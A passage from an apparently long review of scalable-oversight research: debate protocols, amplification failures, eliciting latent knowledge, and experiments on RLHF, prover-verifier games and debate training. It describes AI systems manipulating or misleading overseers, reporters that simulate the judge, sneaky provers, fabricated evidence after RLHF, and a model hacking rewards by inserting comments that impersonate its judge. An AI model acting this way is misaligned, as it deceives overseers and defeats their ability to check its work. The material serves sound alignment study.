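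This example also shows a practical problem with prover-estimator debate. The proof's limit on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims but about 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies, so the theorem assumes q stays small. Li and colleagues' protocol handles the 99 studies easily, because Bob only has to pick one at random from those Alice says support her.

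Other questions are inherently unstable. One wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof, and one security hole can be enough to compromise a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope debaters can prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the parts that depend on noisy evidence. But practical plans often depend on many uncertain judgments that must all be right, as did the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected.

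Claims of safety are especially likely to be unstable. If Alice argues town by town that none of a future's million towns contains a prison camp, one exception makes her conclusion false, so ρ is a million. If Bob instead argues that a particular town contains a camp, his conclusion rests on one sub-claim, so ρ is 1. These rules therefore favour accusations over reassurances. A judge who followed them would reject a future that Alice defended town by town, whether it was a siren world or a good one.

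Alice might find a more stable argument for the good future. If each town had several independent safeguards, any two of which would prevent a camp, her claim about each town would be more robust, although she would still have to cover all the towns. A judge who requires stability therefore gives Alice a reason to propose plans with safety margins. The theorems don't establish how often good plans can meet this requirement, which is an empirical question. They also assume the human answers at the bottom are correct, so a stable argument offers no protection if the judge has the same bias about most of its sub-claims.

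### Certifying an answer and learning it

The theorems establish that good strategies exist, but the debaters still have to learn them in training. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the truth. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires the answers that the debate is supposed to provide. For real training, they suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. They also point out that if Alice's average score is below a known threshold, training has failed. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach, but their results are purely theoretical.

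*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that a system may be unable to learn an answer through debate even when debate can certify it. Earlier theorems mostly assume that the debaters can predict the judge. But debaters who know how she will rule on every argument can also work out the right answers, so they have nothing left to learn. In the paper's model, the debaters know only that the judge is one of a set of possible judges. They debate one question after another and see each verdict, but never find out whether it led to the right answer.

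In a simple example of what can go wrong, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The good argument always leads the judge to the right answer. If Alice uses the bad one, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice does not know which answer is right or which argument is good, so she starts at random, keeps a combination while it wins and drops it when it loses. If Bob always objects, she finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 defeats. If Bob always gives in, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument and wins every round.

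Bob's objective may not give him a reason to object. If he is judged by his worst-case losses, objecting doesn't help him, because in the worst case Alice has an unbeatable argument every time and he loses every debate either way. The paper recommends judging him by his regret, which counts only the debates he could have won. This corrects the theoretical objective, but in this example a Bob trained on his actual results would learn to object even without the change, because objecting wins him more debates.

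In another example, debaters who minimise their own regret can still get half the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that developers explore cooperative training. Debaters may learn faster this way, but the approach assumes that both are trying to find the right answer, and debate was meant to work without that assumption.

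The paper's results on wrong verdicts are a problem for cooperative debaters too. Suppose the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some questions every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, it can keep the mistakes caused by k wrong labels to slightly more than k when k is large. The examples behind these results are artificial, and real judges may be easier to learn from. But a developer who knows the judge is wrong 1 per cent of the time cannot assume the trained system will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

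## Failures inside amplification

The debate protocols rely on a second system that has a reason to object, but amplification has no such opponent. When a question is too large for the human, H, to study herself, nearly everything she knows about it comes from her AI assistants.

### What the assistants tell the human

Armstrong criticised this dependence in a 2018 post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He calls the first assistant A[0], and each later assistant, A[n+1], learns to imitate H working with copies of A[n]. Suppose that after many rounds H has to set a country's transport policy. Some copies summarise the evidence for her, and others predict what each policy would do. Armstrong argues that they could push her to any decision by how they phrase their reports.

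If the copies told coordinated lies, H couldn't find out. Armstrong is more worried about a bias they all share, because it doesn't require them to conspire. Suppose every copy slightly favours trams. One summarises a passenger survey, another forecasts costs, a third lists the risks, and each makes trams look a little better than they are. H sees that the three reports agree and approves the trams. She could ask another copy to check the plan for side effects, but that copy would favour trams too.

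Armstrong also questions the assumption that each round of amplification preserves alignment. An assistant is safe only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. A developer might be able to show that A[n+1] is safe on the tasks A[n] already did, with the same powers. But she wants to give A[n+1] larger tasks and more options, and its record on the old tasks doesn't establish that it will be safe with these.

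Splitting up the work makes this harder. An assistant driving someone to a meeting may need to know whether it can run over a pigeon, and the answer would change if the pigeon were the last of its species. If every assistant needs the full context to avoid such mistakes, delegation saves much less work than it seems to.

### Selection over several rounds

Armstrong points out that H may herself search for whatever pleases her most, which imitation was supposed to avoid. Suppose she asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, gives each a different starting point, and stops them all as soon as she sees a plan she likes. By imitating this process, A[n+1] learns to produce acceptable plans quickly. If H keeps working this way, Armstrong expects A[n+4] to be extremely good at manipulating her.

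For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the plans from A[n] are oversold, meaning that they sound much better than they are. H accepts an oversold plan half the time and an ordinary plan a tenth of the time. Each round of selection then makes the odds that a plan is oversold five times higher, even if no assistant wants to deceive her. If each new assistant reproduces the mix of plans that H accepted, about 5 per cent of the plans from A[n+1] are oversold, and the share rises to 20, 56 and 86 per cent over the next three rounds.

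The result resembles a marketing world, which a search selects because it is the best at seeming good. But H follows the cautious rule Armstrong recommended in 2014 and takes the first acceptable plan instead of looking for the best one. Using the rule once does little damage in this example, because oversold plans are still only 5 per cent of what she accepts. The damage builds up because each assistant learns from plans H has already accepted.

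The figures assume that H's acceptance depends partly on chance. If she applied the same exact standard every time, A[n+1] would learn to produce only plans that met it, and her acceptance alone would not select among those plans. Stopping at the first acceptable plan would still favour speed, and making a plan persuasive may be quicker than making it good.

H could add a test for corrupted assistants, but the test would favour assistants that look uncorrupted. Some of these would be honest, but Armstrong thinks a corrupted assistant might look saintly more easily than an honest one would.

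He also describes how H could become the manipulator. Suppose she trusts herself to work with A[3] but not whoever will work with A[10]. She might ask her assistants for phrases that will steer those later people towards the right decisions, and test the phrases on herself. She would believe she was protecting the project, but the next assistant would learn manipulation by imitating her.

A commenter who worked with Ought replied that amplification divides work into tasks that people can understand, so researchers could inspect them to find where something went wrong. He admitted that this becomes harder once an assistant has learned to imitate the whole process. Armstrong thought developers could easily patch his two examples. He objected to patching a method until nobody can find more holes, because that gives no reason to think there are none.

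### Reliability amplification

Christiano had already proposed two more systematic defences in 2016. Reliability amplification deals with occasional random failures by members of the group, and security amplification deals with inputs that make every member fail.

Chance failures matter because at least one is likely in a large group. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 per cent of tasks, H uses it for ten subtasks, and any one failure spoils the whole answer. The combined system then fails 9.6 per cent of the time. If a new assistant learns to imitate the combined system, and H uses the new assistant for ten subtasks, the failure rate rises to 63 per cent.

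Christiano's remedy is to give each task to three agents, who discuss it, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals they approve. If the two good agents can always recognise each other's work, the group fails only when at least two agents are bad. When each agent fails independently with probability ε, the chance of this is

3ε² − 2ε³

or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. The table gives the failure rate when H uses ten subtasks in every round and the new assistant imitates the result exactly.

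| Rounds of amplification | No voting, starting at 1 per cent | Voting, starting at 1 per cent | Voting, starting at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 | 9.6 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 2 | 63 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 3 | 99.996 per cent | 0.0002 per cent | 39 per cent |

Voting therefore works only if the assistants are reliable enough to begin with. In this example, the failure rate falls with each round if it starts below about 3 per cent and rises if it starts much above that.

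Real votes would be harder to arrange. Three good agents might propose three different transit plans, none with a majority. If the group adopts one agent's first step and that agent then fails, the other two may not understand its plan well enough to continue it. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could also argue for mistakes too subtle for them to notice. Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

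The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. If a question makes each agent fail 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three will fail about 65 per cent of the time, so voting makes failure more likely. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a more recent method of combining models, whose safety guarantees hold even if an adversary controls some of them. The method requires more than half of the models to be good, and how to obtain good models is left open.

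### Security amplification

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy of H to sabotage the project. Ten copies who read the same argument would all become saboteurs, so a vote among them would not help.

The attack can also spread. Suppose H asks ten copies of herself for help, each of them asks ten more, and so on for six levels. One of the million copies at the bottom reads a document that contains the argument, is convinced, and includes it in her answer. If each copy above her does the same, the argument reaches H after convincing only six copies, even though H never saw the document.

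Christiano's defence is to divide every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He measures the complexity of a question Q by

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of getting Q by picking questions at random in some well-meaning way. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity below which nobody can divide questions further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can divide any question until each person sees only safe pieces. Attacking the group is then harder than attacking one person. Christiano hopes to repeat this by building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack remains.

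A piece counts as simpler than the original question if it could have come from many other questions. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano roughly calculated that if each question has 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about five bits of information, so someone who sees the piece could guess the original question with a probability of at most 1/32. He expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

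People can partly test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year of full-time work. Christiano guesses that deliberate attempts would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions. He therefore thinks people could feasibly test the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and would be surprised if they included an attack on a careful person. He would feel unsafe relying on 10³⁰ questions, and doesn't know where between these numbers attacks would begin to appear.

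Persuasive arguments are a difficult case because someone eventually has to evaluate them. Christiano suggested that H look at an abstract record of the evaluation instead of the argument itself. The record might show that a conclusion followed from two premises without revealing their content, and she would ask whether those steps justified being convinced. He recognised that an attacker might construct an argument that convinced her, had a convincing record, and remained convincing at every further level of abstraction, much as a siren world passes each added check. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and was unsure whether such an argument should count as an attack.

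In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a group can be vulnerable even if nobody in it is. A group flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, so an attacker could write a question that makes the group run a program of his choice. Each person would follow a few harmless instructions, as some computer attacks rearrange pieces of a program's own code without adding any. Saunders added that people who see very little of a question may be less able to notice such an attack. Christiano later accepted that his particular method of dividing questions could not provide security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

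### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders won $2,000 for pointing out that people were discussing two different versions of amplification, which he calls high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

With high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task and can read as much of the material as time allows. People can use their common sense and could start working this way immediately. But this approach is less secure, because anyone who can read a whole report can also read an attack, and a larger group exposes more people to attacks.

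In low-bandwidth oversight, each person can receive only a limited set of messages, though she can pass other information along without looking at it. Saunders equates Christiano's figure of a set of 10⁸ messages with about ten words of typical English or six pixels of a simple greyscale image, and his figure of 10³⁰ with about 38 words or 24 pixels. Researchers could in principle record how a person responds to every message in such a set and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table, consulted often enough, could produce a good transport policy should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

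Security now requires giving up knowledge that people can use only when they see a whole problem. A translator understands a sentence partly through habits she can't describe, and she can't apply them to one word at a time. Christiano accepts that a group working this way might end up recommending a dictionary. He hopes it could learn to use outside experts safely and recover some abilities by reasoning explicitly. He had played three rounds of a game in which debaters argued about what was in a picture. A claim that it showed a cat led to claims about pointed ears, then about the angle between two lines, and finally about one pixel, which the judge could check. He thought the honest side could win quite easily. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and reducing a picture to pixels is easier than reducing a policy to facts.

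Low-bandwidth oversight also requires people to work out in advance how to divide tasks safely, including hard philosophical ones. With high-bandwidth oversight, they could leave some of this to the judgement of whoever does the task. Saunders warns against combining the intuitive appeal of the high-bandwidth version with Christiano's optimism, which was mainly about the low-bandwidth one. The distinction made him more nervous about amplification, though he thought the high-bandwidth version might be useful for limited tasks over a limited time.

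### Goals that nobody in the group chose

The group may pursue a harmful goal even if no outsider attacks it and every member tries to help. Christiano describes two ways this could happen in HCH, the idealised group of humans consulting copies of themselves.

Some patterns of behaviour spread through a group better than others. Suppose copies of H pass on advice they find useful. Advice that makes its readers want to repeat it will become more common, whether or not it is good. Christiano worries that such patterns could eventually become powerful processes with goals of their own. He thinks reliability and security amplification could probably prevent this if applied to groups as well as individuals, but says researchers lack the tools to analyse the problem.

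People can also create a goal-directed process by asking two reasonable questions. A copy of H first asks what the user wants and receives a description of his values. She then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. If the description is slightly wrong, that behaviour may include stopping the user from correcting it. For example, the description might include a mayor's wish for the shortest possible journeys but omit his wish for residents to have a say. A plan that maximises the described values might then involve hiding residents' complaints from him, because he would change the plan if he heard them.

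When readers asked what the copy should do instead, Christiano suggested asking what she should do given her best guess about the user's values. She can then still learn more about what the user wants, and reject a step meant to stop him from interfering. Christiano thought a group could probably do all its planning this way, but he wasn't sure. People would also have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, which he considered an important unsolved problem.

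### Decompositions that cannot be checked

A wrong answer can also come from a decomposition that looks sound. In a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments, Barnes explained that the equivalent for amplification is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smallest factor into 1,000 ranges that seem equally likely to contain it, and asks a different assistant about each range. None of them can find out, so each gives the most likely answer, which is that its range contains no factor. All but one are right, and H wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

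An assistant that is guessing could say so, but one that has learned to give likely answers may not. According to Barnes, people cannot always tell a flawed tree of questions from a sound one without unpacking the whole tree. If each question splits into ten, a tree with six levels has a million questions at the bottom. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to say that something is wrong, but in amplification the next assistant learns the false answer. Barnes planned another post about the problem, but a later reader could not find it.

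### Yudkowsky's challenges

Yudkowsky sent Christiano a long list of objections in 2018. He began with a point they agreed on, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. If kind people each carry out one step of a program that none of them understands, their kindness does not affect what the program does. Yudkowsky called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them.

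He asked how a group whose members each worked for one day and started out knowing only arithmetic could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Either somebody would have to understand the method, or the members would be running an intelligent program they didn't understand. Christiano answered that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that didn't do those kinds of optimisation, and combine them in ways that didn't introduce them. He proposed experiments on simple tasks to find out how far people can divide up intellectual work.

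Yudkowsky considered imitation the most interesting part of the approach. Suppose an AI is asked for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and is trained only on whether the program works. The program might also secretly send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would add nothing she wouldn't have added, but an imitation that merely looks right to people could include any harm they can't detect. He also argued that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be a superintelligence, so developers would need to have solved the problem before they could begin.

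Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that a stronger, amplified overseer could inspect how a weaker assistant reached its answers, and that other techniques could find situations where the assistant would behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky showed him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also agreed that the method would be useless if it made an AI a million times slower, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

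Neither changed the other's overall view. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its designers already had one, though he continued to recommend funding Christiano's work. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought other approaches faced them too, and he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about solving them.

### Whether corrigibility would prevent manipulation

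Much of Christiano's optimism rests on corrigibility. A corrigible assistant tries to help H and to keep her informed and in control, even if it doesn't fully know her values. Wei Dai, who often questioned Christiano about amplification, commented under Armstrong's post that he regretted that Ajeya Cotra's article, Armstrong's main source, did not mention this central part of the scheme. An assistant with slightly wrong values might have a reason to manipulate H into accepting them, but it would seem to take a larger error for an assistant trying to be corrigible to manipulate her. Dai added that this advantage might not be real, and that H would have to want to be corrigible herself.

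Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work, and that it did not resolve contradictions in human values. Christiano didn't see why contradictions in particular were a problem. Armstrong then argued in a separate post that strong corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and is redundant once that understanding is available.

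Corrigible assistants would not coordinate to lie to H, which would answer part of Armstrong's critique. Corrigibility offers less protection against a bias the assistants don't know they have. An assistant that wants to keep H in control also has to choose what to tell her first, and there is no agreed definition of which choices manipulate her when her preferences are unsettled.

Dai's own objection, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, was that assistants may be unable to learn corrigibility from people who see only small pieces of a task. Being helpful means understanding what someone meant, imagining how they would react, and weighing their request against their other interests. People do much of this without knowing how. If people see only fragments of a task, they can't use this knowledge, and the assistant learns to take requests too literally. If they see whole tasks, they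 are vulnerable to attack, and a corrupted person would teach the assistant the wrong idea of helpfulness. Learning from outside experts involves the same choice, because the experts could be corrupted too.

Dai imagined a user who asks an AI to make him some money. The AI doesn't know that he would object to hacking, so it hacks into a bank, undetected. Christiano called this incompetence rather than a failure of corrigibility. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. Christiano thought a competent assistant could avoid such mistakes, and that a single mistake would not prevent the user from correcting it later. This reply lowers the standard an assistant has to meet, but it depends on the user finding out what happened in time to act.

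Dai received $5,000, the largest share of the prize, for the post and the surrounding discussion. He continued to argue that amplification could be safe if people divided tasks finely enough, or as capable as its competitors, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match only particular training methods, and that the danger of learning from people who can be corrupted was a separate problem. By his account, amplification would therefore not protect a developer who lets her assistant learn from people reading whole documents.

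## Systems trained to give answers the judge will accept

A system trained on human judgments may learn to predict what people will say instead of what is true. The difference is hard to detect, because a system that tells the judge what she already believes gives the right answer whenever she is right.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an imaginary security system to explain the problem. An AI guards a diamond by operating a vault's complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate how good the predicted videos look, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

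Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so she can judge them only by the video. In a version from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and walks out with the real one. The video looks perfect, so training rewards the AI for letting this happen. More cameras would make the trick harder, but the AI would then search for actions that look good on all of them.

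To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take account of the photograph. In that sense it has information about the theft, which Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge. They propose adding a second output to the AI, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, the judge can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

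### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, such as clumsy break-ins, and have to hope that it will also answer honestly about cases nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the information in the predictor into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

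Suppose the judge labels 10,000 videos and gets every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator then both score 10,000, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. If she mislabels 50 videos, the direct translator answers those 50 correctly and loses 50 points, while the human simulator copies her mistakes and still scores 10,000.

This assumes that the simulator predicts her perfectly. More generally, suppose that the questions have yes-or-no answers, the translator is always right, the judge is wrong in a fraction w of cases, and the simulator mispredicts her in a fraction m. Then

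simulator's score − translator's score = w − m

If the judge is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the simulator mispredicts her 3 per cent of the time, the honest translator scores two points higher than the simulator. A more capable simulator that mispredicts her only 0.2 per cent of the time beats the translator by 0.8 points. More careful labelling lowers the judge's error rate, but even if she never makes a mistake, the translator can only tie with a perfect simulator.

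Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors.) They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their objections therefore show that a method could fail, but not how likely that is.

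### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

One way to penalize a reporter that copies the observer watching the video is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer does. A trusted operator could run the vault by hand, try to fool the observer, and then say what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90, and notices nothing. A reporter that copied the observer would give the wrong answer and lose points.

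But a reporter could also predict what a person would conclude after checking all 100 flaws. Its answers would match the operator's labels throughout training and be wrong only later, when the AI used a trick beyond human understanding, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory.

Debate and amplification might extend what people understand. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both work as intended, and still find a gap between what the judge understands and what a model can learn. People and their assistants learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow, while gradient descent keeps any adjustment that improves predictions. Gradient descent may need much less compute. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same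 compute, the predictor could therefore use methods that even a well-assisted judge does not know, and the reporter could get a perfect score by simulating that judge.

They also consider imitative generalisation, the approach Barnes had mentioned to Filan, which would search directly for the changes to people's beliefs that let them make the best predictions. But the most accurate picture of the world might not include familiar ideas such as "diamond" and "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was safe.

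Another option is to keep the labels and penalise the simulator for how it works. The direct translator might be simpler, because the predictor has already located the diamond, whereas the simulator has to model a person's thinking. But if the predictor tracks individual atoms, translating its knowledge into human terms could be harder.

Developers might instead change how the predictor works and see whether this disrupts the reporter's answers. Astral Codex Ten compares this to giving a Japanese recording to a translator of Chinese who is suspected of inventing his translations. If he translates it fluently, he was probably inventing the others too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass by using that state as a source of random numbers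 to choose among the possibilities a person would consider after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without reporting the information in it.

### What the overseer would have to know

Christiano had earlier called knowledge of this kind "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if someone can check it, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions also happens to provide it. A person can check what her bank statement says, but if someone has tampered with the account, the amount of money she really controls may be inaccessible. Similarly, a developer can find out whether an argument convinces people but may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

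Refusing to rely on inaccessible information would be a competitive disadvantage. A company that managed only what it could quickly measure would let its software deteriorate and lose its customers' goodwill. Christiano worried that people who could ask their AI systems only questions whose answers they could check would similarly be outcompeted by systems that acted on all the information they had. He therefore doubted that amplification or debate could be a complete solution.

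In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what an overseer would need to avoid this problem. The overseer is the whole arrangement, such as a human assisted by a debate. It should be better informed than the system it oversees, however one describes that system's beliefs. For example, if a chess program's moves make sense only if we assume a pawn is worth a certain amount, that assumption counts as one of its beliefs. Attributing beliefs this way is called ascription.

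The comparison is made from the standpoint of someone deciding whether to trust the overseer. Let E stand for her own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the system's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, she expects the overseer's estimate to be right on average, whatever she learns about what the two believe. Suppose the overseer predicts 20,000 passengers for a tram line, while the system acts as though there will be 35,000. If she would still expect about 20,000 after hearing both figures, and would side with the overseer in the same way on every other question, the overseer dominates.

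A method of oversight is ascription universal if, for every possible computation, some version of the method dominates it. Christiano hopes that this version would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. If the system then planned to trick the overseer, the person relying on the overseer would not expect the plan to work. She could be wrong, since the definition concerns what she believes, but she would no longer have the specific worry raised by the vault example.

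This is a demanding standard. Suppose a system makes its predictions by simulating every atom in a room where two people are talking. The simulation contains a great deal of information about the people, but the overseer would have to extract it from the movements of the atoms. The direct translator has to do the same to find the diamond. Christiano did not think any practical form of debate or amplification was likely to meet the standard without additional mechanisms. Meeting it is harder still with low-bandwidth oversight, which already gives up some of what people know.

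### Training on human approval

The vault is hypothetical, but developers already train chatbots on human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Both tasks had known answers, which the researchers used to check the human evaluators.

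The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This was a realistic substitute for human ratings because the evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two easiest tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than correctness did.

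Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether the output came from before or after training. The freelancers could consult the story but had only three minutes, while the students had ten minutes. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but it had a large effect on the evaluators.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
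|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 per cent | 41.0 → 65.1 per cent |
| Chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 per cent | 46.7 → 70.2 per cent |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 per cent | 29.6 → 47.9 per cent |

After training, the models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests. The researchers tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

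Later work cast serious doubt on the explanation for these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the story questions received the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but not for being right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to answer the question. Under these conditions, it could learn to be persuasive but not to be correct.

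Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with chatbot users' preferences as the reward. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Part of the original effect may therefore have depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

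They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two set-ups, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They also do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is best read as evidence about a judge who rewards arguments she cannot check. This case matters for oversight, but it differs from the vault because the model usually did not know the answer it was supposedly hiding.

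### Solutions a weaker checker can follow

If training on approval can favour persuasive answers, developers might train for answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role.

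In each round of training, the verifier first learned to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier provers, and the prover then learned to convince the new verifier. In the ideal outcome, the verifier accepts every helpful solution, and no sneaky prover of the same kind can make it accept an incorrect one.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the prover became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to assess. As the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had judged solutions in training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because the flaws grew more subtle. The method therefore produced both a clearer helpful prover and a more skilful deceiver, and developers would have to make sure that they deployed only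 the helpful one.

Clarity also came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover in the game reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. The paper proposes training a solver to get the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

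In Kim and Lee's experiment with smaller models, the solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained in roughly the original way 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee suggest that the original method may have done badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

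Both games need problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are correct. Neither experiment tested whether a system that learns to write clear mathematics would also write clear transit plans, though a developer can hope so.

### Training debaters

Debate is meant to work without known answers, using only the judge's verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters through self-play on questions about stories, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time. They reported that this made judges more accurate. They left open whether debate could also stop a system from learning to exploit the judge during training.

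In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training and could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems on its own.

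In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob first added a short critique. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The same model learned to play both roles. In both versions, the researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. A third version rewarded correct answers directly and served as an approximate upper limit.

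In the baseline, Alice's accuracy soon fell while her reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. She declared problems flawed and learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

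With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, only slightly higher than the baseline's 72.6 per cent. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on the right answers, which reached 77.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

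These figures combine four debate runs with different settings, three baseline runs and one run with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

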